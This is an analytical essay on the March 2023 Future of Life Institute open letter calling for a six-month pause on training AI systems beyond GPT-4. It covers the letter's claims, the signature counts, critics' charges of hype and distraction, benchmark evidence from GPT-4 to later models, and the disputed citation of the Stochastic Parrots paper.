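# Cynical readings of the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month AI pause

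## What the letter asked for and how it was received

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI laboratories to stop, for at least six months, training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The company OpenAI had released GPT-4, a language model, about a week earlier. Newspapers around the world reported the letter from 29 March. Its signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and several of the best-known researchers in the field. No major laboratory announced a pause in response, but the letter started an argument over whether a pause made sense and whom the letter served. Some critics said that it advertised the technology it warned about, or drew attention away from harms that AI systems were already causing, or suited signatories who wanted time to catch up with OpenAI.

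The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, above all advanced AI. Five people founded it in 2014, including the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, its president, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Years before GPT-4, it published the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 statement on responsible development, and pressed governments to restrict autonomous weapons. The Musk Foundation was a major donor, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Reuters first called it the primary donor, then corrected the story.

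GPT-4 came out while companies were hurrying to launch products similar to ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released in late 2022. Microsoft had put billions of dollars into OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, presented a new Bing search engine built on OpenAI's technology with the words "a race starts today". FLI used the same word when it wrote of an "out-of-control race". At Google, a member of the management team declared a "Code Red" and set up a fast-track review to get AI products out sooner. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an MIT student paper that was not peer-reviewed, reports both Nadella's remark and the Code Red. Struckman and Kupiec also questioned early signatories of the letter, including the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, who described companies worried that the market would be "a winner-take-all competition". Meanwhile, Meta's language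 model LLaMA had leaked onto a file-sharing network days after its release, as Akhil (2023) noted in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*.

### The text

The letter fills about two pages. It opens with the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence can pose profound risks to society and humanity". A footnote cites twelve books and papers, and some of the researchers listed soon objected to how FLI had used their work. Another footnote cites press interviews on the dangers of AI with Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the chief executives of OpenAI and Google's DeepMind laboratory. A paragraph later FLI makes the stronger claim that current systems "are now becoming human-competitive at general tasks". It cites a Microsoft paper on early experiments with GPT-4 and OpenAI's own technical report, both from companies with a stake in the model.

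The letter then asks four questions beginning "Should we": whether to let machines flood public communication with propaganda, whether to automate away every job, whether to build nonhuman minds that might one day replace people, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. The systems of 2023 could plausibly spread propaganda and eliminate jobs, but not replace humanity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who surveyed the reactions soon after publication and favoured the letter, wished that FLI had kept these two kinds of worry separate. He was confident that FLI had mixed them on purpose, because a pause in training was the only readily available step that would help prepare for dealing with either kind.

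FLI answers its own questions by saying that such decisions should not fall to "unelected tech leaders", and that laboratories should develop powerful systems only when they can be confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. Zvi thought this burden of proof was not far from a ban. FLI also cites OpenAI's recent statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replies that it agrees and that the point "is now".

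The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months that included "all key actors". Existing products would stay on the market and most AI research would continue; by Zvi's estimate, at most four organisations in the world could have trained anything above GPT-4 in those six months. Jeremy Kahn pointed out in Fortune on the first day, in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023), that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had not defined "more powerful" or explained how anyone would verify compliance. Two days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), FLI staff suggested using the total computation in a training run as a stand-in for power. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, the letter said, "governments should step in and institute a moratorium".

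Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing the result. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a standard that most readers know from criminal trials. Researchers should meanwhile work on making existing systems more accurate, transparent and reliable. For governments there is a list of seven measures:

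- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI;
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
- watermarking and other ways to tell real material from synthetic and to trace leaked models;
- a system of auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public funding for technical safety research;
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption.

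Little on this list depends on a belief in superhuman machines. Liability, auditing and watermarking would apply just as well to a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, which is one reason even some hostile readers agreed with parts of the letter. FLI closes the letter by promising a long "AI summer" and naming precedents for holding a technology back: human cloning, changes to the human germline, eugenics, and gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them.

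### Dates and signatures

Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter. They consulted Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the heads of several non-profit groups. According to FLI, the other signatories took no part in the drafting and learned of the letter only when asked to sign. FLI approached hundreds of researchers and people in industry in the weeks before publication and held the text under a press embargo, which helps explain the week between the letter's date and the first reports.

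The text spread on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added names. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop Dangerous AI Race Is a Huge Mess* lists Altman, Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among those impersonated. In Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre confirmed that the signatures of Altman and Bill Gates were fake. FLI stopped displaying new names while it checked them. Vice reported that employees of Microsoft and Google DeepMind had signed, but nobody from OpenAI had.

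This episode explains most of the confusion over how many people signed. Kahn reported more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March. On 31 March, Reuters reported more than 1,800, while Akhil claimed over 30,000 in the newsletter of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Reporters most likely counted the names on display, while FLI counted the names people had submitted; Zvi mentions a processing backlog at the time. An FLI PDF from 5 May shows 27,565, fewer than the newsletter had claimed, which would fit with staff still clearing or discarding entries. A year after the letter was published, Aguirre (2024) wrote of more than 30,000 in *The Pause Letter*. The letter's page showed 31,810 in August 2026, the same figure *FLI Open Letters* had shown that May.

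Struckman and Kupiec give a much higher number of signatures, over 50,000 in less than two months. They name no source, and the Future of Life Institute's own published count from those weeks is little more than half as large. Their figure may be a total of unchecked submissions. The figure of 31,810 is better to use, though it too has limits. The institute says that for one of its letters it routinely verifies email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has its vetting team review signatures, but contacts only some signatories directly.

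### Objections that take the letter at its word

On 30 March, David Meyer (2023) sorted the first wave of criticism under five headings in his Fortune article *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*. Three of the headings covered criticisms that did not question anyone's sincerity.

One group thought a pause was impractical. Tim Hwang, chief executive of the data company FiscalNote, told Meyer that the letter raised valid concerns but that nobody could tell an entire industry to stop making money, with tens of billions of dollars at stake. FiscalNote was then letting ChatGPT draw on its data, so his objection could also be read as self-interested. Arati Prabhakar, the White House science adviser, responded to talk of pulling the plug by saying she was not sure "there is a single plug". FLI replied that the laboratories might themselves like a pause but feared being the only one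 to stop, and that a public commitment by all of them would remove that fear. Zvi argued similarly that six months would hardly slow anyone down, but that a first act of cooperation would make later, more important ones easier.

Others worried about China. The technology investor Daniel Petre asked, "Do you really think the Chinese are going to stop?" The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank friendly to large technology companies, wanted the United States to speed up. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. That answer also counts against the view that the pause was meant to help OpenAI's competitors catch up, since they would have had the same six months.

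A third complaint concerned precedent. Andrew Ng, a deep learning pioneer who ran an AI company, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He argued that only governments could enforce it, and that having governments halt technologies they do not understand is "awful innovation policy". The economist Tyler Cowen added that temporary government measures tend to become permanent. Zvi objected that the pause was not a government programme. That is true of the letter's first request but not of its fallback, where Ng and Cowen had a point. Zvi did accept one technical worry, that computing hardware would pile up during a much longer pause and allow a sudden leap once training resumed. He did not think six months was long enough for that.

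Meyer's list leaves out people who found the letter too mild. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superhuman AI, wrote in his Time essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) that a six-month pause would be better than nothing, but he refused to sign because he thought the letter was "asking for too little". Altman instead complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023).

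All of these objections could be correct even if every signatory meant every word.

### Cynical readings

A cynical reading explains the letter by an interest it served, not by the reasons it gave. Meyer's first heading covers such readings: "The signatories over-hype A.I. and generally have the wrong motivations." This combines two accusations, one about the letter's consequences and one about what FLI wanted. The linguist Emily Bender made the first when she wrote of "unhinged A.I. hype, helping those building this stuff sell it", a complaint that Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" already described. Bender and the German critic Jürgen Geuter also found the letter suspect because they associated FLI, which published it, with longtermism, the view that humanity's distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions.

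The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that the letter did nothing to address harms such as careless misinformation, the unpaid use of artists' work and leaks of personal data. This is an ordinary objection to the letter's contents. Narayanan came closer to a cynical reading on Twitter, in a passage that Kahn quotes, where he suspected that the letter "will benefit the companies that it is supposed to regulate". He did not accuse anyone of intending that result.

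An effect claim is a claim that the letter would benefit someone, whatever the people who wrote and signed it wanted. A motive claim is a claim that someone wrote or signed it in order to gain that benefit. Suppose a woman petitions the town council against a block of flats at the end of her street, arguing that it will bring traffic, and the flats would also spoil her view. The claim that she will keep her view if the council agrees is an effect claim. Anyone can check it from her window, and it is true however much she dreads the traffic. The claim that she wrote the petition to keep her view is a motive claim. To judge it, checking the view would help less than knowing whether she had complained about traffic before anyone planned the flats, what she told her friends, and whether she would accept a lower building that brought just as many cars.

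The evidence on the letter's effects is the record of what happened afterwards to sales, investment, press coverage and laws, and of which companies gained ground. Publicity alone could have produced a benefit from hype, but no pause took place during which anyone could catch up, so the catch-up charge can at most be a claim about what a pause would have done or what somebody hoped for. Evidence on motives includes what people had said before they stood to gain, what they did while asking others to stop, private messages and testimony, and who drafted the text. It has to be gathered person by person. Musk incorporated an AI company in the month of the letter, which is a good reason to examine his motives, but it isn't evidence about the motives of a professor of robot ethics in Bristol who also signed.

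### The laboratories' response and Tegmark's account

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not comment on the first day. A spokesman for Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI researchers, told Kahn it was "helpful that people are beginning to debate" approaches to safety, but made no commitments. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, but he was correcting an early draft of the letter, not announcing a pause. A year later, Aguirre wrote that the companies "have not paused" and had if anything sped up.

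"I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," Tegmark told Reed Albergotti (2023) in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, a Semafor interview six months after the letter was published. He said his main goal had been to legitimise the subject, because people who were anxious about AI kept quiet for fear of looking like Luddites. He considered the letter an overwhelming success by that measure, and cited the US Senate hearings that followed.

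Struckman and Kupiec heard much the same from signatories within two months of publication, which suggests that Tegmark's explanation was not just an excuse he found after the request had failed. They wrote to 143 early signatories and received 37 contributions, 21 of them through conversations. Almost none of the 37 had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" and signed anyway. They mostly wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and one of them, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Thirty-seven volunteers are a small sample, and people seldom admit a selfish motive to a researcher. Still, a person who expects no pause is unlikely to have signed in order to profit from one, so these answers are evidence against the catch-up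 charge as a general account of why people signed. They are much weaker evidence against the charge of hype, because Tegmark wanted the letter to make people talk about how powerful AI had become, and the critics who called it an advertisement were objecting to exactly that.

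## The charge that the letter was hype in the form of criticism

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in *You're Doing It Wrong*, an essay he posted on Medium on 1 February 2021. Promoters of AI, self-driving cars, genetic engineering and blockchain had all promised to transform society within a few years, and Vinsel had lost patience with critics who believed them. In the essay's central passage, which Belshaw reproduces in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Vinsel wrote that these critics "invert boosters' messages", meaning that they accept the picture of extraordinary change but warn of its dangers instead of promising benefits.

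Vinsel defined criti-hype as criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". The critic repeats an exaggerated claim from people who are selling a technology, and gives it the added authority of someone who seems to have nothing to sell. He also faulted academics, writing that since at least the 1990s university researchers had received significant grants to study the social and moral side of one emerging technology after another, and that many had repeated or even inflated the promises of executives and engineers.

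The Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma* (2020) is an earlier example of criticism that also works as hype. In it, former employees of technology companies confess to building machines that manipulate people's minds. In an interview quoted by the education blog Curmudgucation (2022), the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow objected that the film assumes the technology did what its makers claim. Social media companies sell advertising by telling advertisers that their software can change what people buy, and a critic who says the same software controls minds gives advertisers much the same message. If targeted advertising has only a small effect, the companies and the critic are both wrong, and both errors help the companies sell advertising.

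Doctorow had adopted the word on his blog Pluralistic the day after Vinsel's essay appeared, comparing such confessions to a humblebrag. One of his examples already concerned AI: scientists who warn that their inventions will put masses of people out of work, "seeming to confess to a sin while actually overpromising on their AI". In a 2022 Pluralistic post, he accused Barack Obama of criti-hype for blaming conspiracy theories on algorithms.

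Some people in the industry liked the word too. LeCun (2023), at Meta, used Twitter to recommend Vinsel's essay on 15 February, about six weeks before newspapers reported the letter. Vice used the essay as the basis for a podcast episode about the fear that a future AI will fire nuclear missiles or turn everyone into paperclips.

### The charge against the letter

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made this charge on the day the letter became news, in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their joint newsletter, AI Snake Oil. Their clearest case was FLI's question about automating away all the jobs. FLI had cited OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 for its claim that AI systems were becoming human-competitive at general tasks, and Kapoor and Narayanan objected that exams written for people show little about how useful a language model is in practice.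 They argued that FLI, by accepting OpenAI's account, made the models look far more powerful than they were even while criticising their careless deployment, and that this helped the companies by presenting them as "creators of otherworldly tools".

They also questioned the letter's warning about propaganda. Language models able to write disinformation had been freely available for some time, they said, but nobody had seen a prominent campaign that used them, because false stories are already easy to write and the difficulty is getting people to read them. They added that warning about propaganda gives a company an excellent excuse for keeping its model secret, and noted that OpenAI had cited this risk as one reason for saying so little about GPT-4.

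Emily Bender went through the letter line by line on Twitter and reached much the same verdict. AI Snake Oil recommended her thread to its readers. Andrew Ng shared the verdict, though he agreed with Bender about little else. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, a letter to his own readers, he called fear of speculative risks "another form of hype about AI" that leads people to overestimate what AI can do. He found ChatGPT "wildly exciting" and opposed any pause. He complained that the people he called doomsayers had told their story better than the optimists, and he wanted the optimists to fight back.

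The argument that these critics share has three premises and a conclusion:

1. FLI overstated what AI systems could do.
2. It took the overstatement from the developers' own papers.
3. Overstating what AI systems can do benefits their developers.
4. So the letter benefited the developers it criticised.

This charge is about the letter's effect. A frightened and honest person could write criti-hype, so evidence of sincerity doesn't rebut the charge. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) records an older accusation that Elon Musk and others raised the alarm about AI to increase sales or win a technological race. The survey responds that Musk had donated $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the accusation. The donation is some evidence about Musk's motives, but not about whether alarm helps sell AI.

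### What the developers' papers measured

For OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company gave its model simulated versions of some thirty exams meant for people, without training it specially for them, and estimated how its scores compared with those of human test-takers. A few of the results, as percentiles, show how much they varied:

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5, its predecessor |
|---|---|---|
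| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | about 90th | about 10th |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 99th–100th | 31st–33rd |
| Graduate Record Examination, writing | about 54th | about 54th |
| Advanced Placement English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 6th–12th | 10th–19th |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

GPT-4 did as well as the best young biologists in the United States, but it solved only 3 of 45 hard problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. It did slightly worse than its predecessor on the mathematics contest. It is hard to infer competence at "general tasks" from these results, and OpenAI did not draw that conclusion. The company wrote in its abstract that GPT-4 was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios", and warned further on that the model still made up facts and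 reasoned badly at times.

So the premise that FLI took its overstatement from the developers is only partly right, because FLI did some of the exaggerating of this source itself. It had better support in the other paper it cited, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who concluded that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early and incomplete version of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth. They had tested an early, text-only version of the model on problems they had invented, such as proving in rhyming verse that there are infinitely many prime numbers and drawing a unicorn in a programming language for technical diagrams. The examples are striking, and Bubeck and his colleagues also described failures, including mistakes in arithmetic and planning ahead. But they judged many of the answers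 themselves and admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same version.

The bar exam result got the most attention, but it looked weaker within two months. In a May 2023 reanalysis, Eric Martínez argued that the original comparison relied heavily on February candidates, many of whom had failed the exam the previous July. According to the summary of his findings in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), GPT-4 scored at only the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 45th of qualified attorneys. On the written parts, which are closest to a lawyer's daily work, it scored at the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys.

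The exam questions may also have been in a language model's training data. OpenAI checked for this, ran each exam again without the questions it found in the data, and reported the lower of the two scores. Nobody outside the company could verify the check. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a study of language models in legal practice, points out that OpenAI gave no details of its training data, citing competitive pressure.

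Even an honest top score on the bar exam would be weaker evidence of ability in a machine than in a person. The examiners do not test whether a young lawyer can remember last week's client meeting or notice a missing document, because people who can pass the exam can usually do both. That assumption fails for a system like GPT-4, which by OpenAI's own account "does not learn from experience". *Caveat Lector* similarly concludes that passing the exam once reveals little about how the model would handle real legal problems, but it still calls the performance impressive because parts of the exam require memos on complicated facts.

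In fairness to FLI, the letter said "now becoming", which is weaker than "now", and a jump from the 10th to the 90th percentile within one generation of models, or even to the 68th, was significant evidence of how fast they were improving. But the critics were right that the sentence overstated what GPT-4 could do in March 2023.

### GPT-4 and its successors

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has since found a way to compare models from different years, which it describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It collects well-defined tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them while it times their work. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks, with tools, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time the task took a person. The model's 50% time horizon is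 the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. The horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model works. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on an earlier set of tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's update Time Horizon 1.1 (2026) put the original GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes, with a plausible range from 1.6 to 6.9. This supports the critics, because no employer could replace a programmer with a system that fails half the time on tasks that take a professional three and a half minutes. The figure probably overstates GPT-4's ability, since METR's professionals were new to each task and somebody who knew the code would have been quicker. It does not settle the matter for every kind of work, because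 GPT-4 could draft a passable letter or summary that would have taken a person much longer, and METR did not test that.

But FLI asked for a pause in training systems *more powerful* than GPT-4. Its questions about minds that might replace people, and about losing control, concerned GPT-4's successors, and someone can share that worry while thinking GPT-4 is a poor programmer. The later figures support the letter here. METR gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, a horizon of an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, from late that year, more than five hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives METR's estimate for that model as at least 16 hours, more than 270 times the horizon of GPT-4, which came out about three years earlier.

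The longest horizons are the least certain. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in January it had measured how long humans take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The tasks are also cleaner than most real jobs, and models do worse on messier work. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, after it had published the GPT-4 figure. These problems are far too small to cancel the trend. Even if the estimate for Mythos Preview were five times too high, the horizon would still have grown more than fiftyfold.

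FLI could not have known these numbers, since METR published the method only in 2025. It did have some evidence about the trend, though this also came from the developer, in the same OpenAI report that FLI cited for GPT-4's abilities. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its final "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. The company fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models, where C is the amount of computation used in training, a and b describe how the loss falls as C grows, and c is the loss that would remain however much computation was used. The smaller models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and the prediction was very accurate. A reader could infer that more computation would go on producing better models, but not which abilities those models would gain, and OpenAI wrote that some abilities remained hard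 to predict.

Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in AI Snake Oil that larger models were no longer the main driver of progress, and that new capabilities and risks would come mostly from the thousands of apps people were building around language models. They were partly right about tools, which METR gives to every model it tests. But GPT-4 had tools in those tests too, and its time horizon was only three and a half minutes. Most of the improvement since then must come from the models that companies trained afterwards, and FLI wanted to pause that training.

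### Whether exaggeration helps the companies

The critics hardly argue for the premise that overstatement benefits developers, because it sounds obvious. Neither AI Snake Oil nor Ng's *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism* names a customer or investor whom the letter won over.

In the advertising case that Doctorow described, the alleged harm is also the product, since advertisers pay to change people's minds. The letter's question about jobs is similar, because an employer who hears that AI might automate away every job may well want to buy it. Loss of control is different, because nobody buys software in the hope that it will ignore instructions. A critic can answer that a machine able to escape its owners must be very capable, and that investors will notice only the capability. That may be true, but a warning about loss of control promotes sales less directly than one about jobs, and it gives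 cautious buyers a reason to stay away.

The most direct evidence that the warning raised money would be a sales presentation that quoted the letter, or testimony from an investor who put money into OpenAI after reading it. A researcher could also describe the same product to two groups of purchasing managers, warn only one group that it is dangerously powerful, and ask both what they would pay. Comparing sales before and after 29 March 2023 would help much less. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier, Microsoft had already invested billions, and ChatGPT was reportedly the fastest-growing consumer application ever when Ng wrote. These facts explain almost any rise in sales that spring better than the letter does.

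Thais (2024) discusses AI hype more generally in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*. She treats researchers as important producers of hype, which is consistent with the letter, since many researchers signed it. She argues that overestimating a technology can expose the public to harmful products, narrow the directions of research and lead to bad policy. These harms to others need not benefit OpenAI. The wider debate has taken place mostly outside academic journals, and *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that rigorously developed the case against worrying about existential risk from AI.

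A further difficulty is that Ng thought the letter's narrative hampered innovation and risked slowing AI down, which would hurt the companies that Kapoor and Narayanan expected it to help. Both effects are possible, since a frightening story might help sell chatbots one year and bring regulation the next. But whether the letter benefited developers on balance then depends on which effect was larger, and a plausible story about marketing isn't enough to determine that. Reassurance has commercial effects too. When Ng and LeCun told the public that fears of runaway AI were unrealistic, they were also telling customers that the products were safe and lawmakers that they could leave the companies alone.

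### The prediction that companies would lock down their models

Kapoor and Narayanan made one testable prediction. They wrote in AI Snake Oil that the letter's hype would "likely lead to models being locked down even more", which would make it harder for outside researchers to fix security flaws.

In one sense companies have done the opposite, by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and alter them. Meta, whose first LLaMA model had leaked, published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, less than four months after the letter. During 2025 METR added several Chinese open-weight models to its measurements, including DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 Thinking and several of Alibaba's Qwen models. It also added gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI, which had not published the weights of a language model since GPT-2 in 2019.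 Academics who want to study the internals of a capable model now have far more choice than they had in March 2023.

The prediction was more accurate for the strongest models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept the weights of their leading systems private and say little about how they train them. But this secrecy predates the letter. OpenAI had already declined to disclose GPT-4's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Competition would have been reason enough for secrecy without FLI's letter.

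Kapoor and Narayanan themselves saw why a general lock-down was unlikely. In the same post, they pointed to a four-gigabyte model, built on LLaMA and in the same class as GPT-3, that ran on a 2020 MacBook Air. They called containing such models "a non-starter". They were right about that, but it is hard to reconcile with their fear that one open letter would help to close the field.

### A charge that fits every warning

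Any warning that a technology is powerful also advertises its power, even when the warning is true. A pharmacist who warns that a painkiller is dangerously strong also tells customers that it will stop their pain, and some of them may buy it for that reason. The warning helps the manufacturer whether or not it is accurate, so knowing whom it helps doesn't tell us how strong the drug is. Critics who call the letter hype therefore still have to show that it exaggerated the power of AI. They showed this for GPT-4 but not for its successors.

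Vinsel's definition gives the letter's defenders a good answer. Criti-hype *feeds on* hype as well as feeding it, so the word applies only to warnings that borrow their account of the technology from the people selling it. Bender drew a similar line in May 2026. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that the companies' own warnings belonged to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", which faults the warnings for lacking evidence. In Pluralistic, Doctorow likewise proposed countering criti-hype by understanding what a technology can and cannot do.

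This suggests that a fairer test than asking who benefits is to set aside every claim that rests only on a developer's word and see how much of the warning is left. FLI's sentence about human-competitive systems does badly on this test, since both of its sources had a stake in GPT-4. The worry about later systems did only somewhat better in 2023, when much of the best evidence for the trend also came from OpenAI. It does much better now that METR has timed its own professionals and scored the models itself. FLI turned out to be more right about the trend than its cited evidence justified.

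The critics can add that borrowed claims lead to badly aimed laws. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers promise, gives the example of software that is supposed to read people's emotions. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, which assumes that the software works. Campaigners then persuaded lawmakers to consider the harm it does to actual people, such as job applicants it misjudges. Kapoor and Narayanan similarly wanted language models to be covered by product safety and consumer protection rules that vary by use. Their gap between claims and law is a fair criticism of the pause, but less so of FLI's requests for auditing and liability.

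Some opponents of the AI companies don't find the charge useful. Blix and Glimmer, who are hostile to the industry, say in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* that calling AI a scam, or calling talk of doom advertising, "falls woefully short" as a way of understanding what the companies are doing. They worry about lost jobs and about governments revoking visas because an AI tool flagged something a person said. A tool can do that kind of damage whether or not its makers have exaggerated its powers.

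## The disputed citation and the charge of distraction

FLI cited some of its future critics as well as the developers. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) is the first work listed in the footnote to the letter's opening sentence, on the "profound risks" of AI systems with human-competitive intelligence. Its four authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (credited as "Shmargaret Shmitchell"), all objected to the letter within days.

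### What the paper argued

Bender and her co-authors asked whether language models could be too big. In 2019 Google's BERT had 340 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and two years later its Switch-C had 1.6 trillion. The four wanted researchers to weigh the drawbacks before building anything larger. Some were environmental, and they cited an estimate that one elaborate training procedure had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than the average person emits in fifty years. Other drawbacks came from the training data. OpenAI had gathered the text for GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. The model therefore learned more from some people's views than from others'.

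The title refers to Bender and colleagues' account of what a language model does. A model learns from text which words tend to follow which, but text contains only the form of language, not its meaning. They concluded that "no actual language understanding is taking place", and called such a system a stochastic parrot because it strings words together by probability, without reference to what they mean. People who read fluent text nevertheless assume that somebody meant it, and Bender and colleagues traced several harms to this habit. Extremists, for instance, could use GPT-3 to fill a message board with invented supporters, so that a new recruit would feel part of a crowd. They also described a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after a machine translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew.

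"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommended that developers collect only as much data as they could document and imagine how a project might fail before starting it. It also asked whether developers could watermark synthetic text to make it detectable.

### Whether the citation was fair

Gebru wrote on Twitter that, according to the paper, one of the biggest harms of language models comes from *claiming* that they have human-competitive intelligence. "They basically say the opposite of what we say and cite our paper?" she added, in remarks quoted in Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*. She was right about the paper's general position but put it more bluntly than the paper had, since some of the harms it describes, such as carbon emissions, would arise whatever anyone claimed.

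Tegmark thought she was reading too much into a footnote. He told Reuters that when FLI cites someone, "it just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not that they endorse the letter or that FLI endorses everything they think.

That is a reasonable rule, but the citation fails it. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors would agree that language models pose serious risks to society, but not that these systems have human-competitive intelligence, and FLI's sentence includes both claims. Suppose a doctor showed that a herbal pill harms cancer patients because they take it in place of treatment that works, and a campaigner cited her for the claim that "powerful herbal medicines can pose profound risks, as research shows". She would agree that the pill is dangerous, but her reason is that it doesn't work. Bender told her followers that the risks were never about AI being "too powerful",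 as NDTV reported.

One passage in the paper supports FLI. In their conclusion, the four authors warned that applications meant to mimic humans believably "bring risk of extreme harms". A program that can pass for a person in writing competes with people at something, and "human-competitive" could mean only that. However, FLI wrote of human-competitive *intelligence* and, two sentences later, of "digital minds", so few readers would have understood the term that narrowly.

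Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had a similar complaint about another work in the same footnote. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) had argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* that researchers on existential risk rarely discuss how today's AI systems might contribute to it. Existing systems could do so, for example, by influencing decisions about climate change or nuclear war. "AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks," Dori-Hacohen told Reuters. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, whose work FLI also cited, stood by the letter.

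Both disputes are about the phrase "with human-competitive intelligence". If FLI had deleted it, the sentence would have read "AI systems can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and both papers would have supported it fairly well. The citation was careless, and it gave readers the impression that the field's best-known critics of large language models shared FLI's view of the models.

### The authors' statement

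On 31 March the four published a joint reply to the letter through DAIR (2023), the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had founded. They agreed with FLI on more than their tone suggests. They supported "provenance and watermarking systems", which they said they had proposed in 2021, and they agreed that unelected technology leaders should not make these decisions. They said academics enjoying an "AI summer" shouldn't make them either, because most depend on Silicon Valley for money. They wanted the people AI systems affect to have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken, and workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering what the models produce.

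They also wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and holding them accountable for their products' output. FLI had asked for liability and audits but not for the disclosure of training data. The four disagreed with FLI more deeply about the race itself. They objected to the idea that society must "adapt" to whatever companies build and can choose only how fast the race goes. They saw the race as a set of decisions that companies make for profit and that regulation can change.

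The statement claims that the letter "addresses none of the ongoing harms" from AI systems, and it lists three such harms. This is true of the first, the exploitation of workers and the taking of data, which FLI did not mention. It is false of the second, the spread of synthetic media, because the letter's proposal for watermarking, which the statement had just praised, is a measure against it. On the third, the concentration of power in a few hands, FLI did object to leaving decisions to technology leaders but proposed nothing to make their companies less powerful.

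### Longtermism as a reason for suspicion

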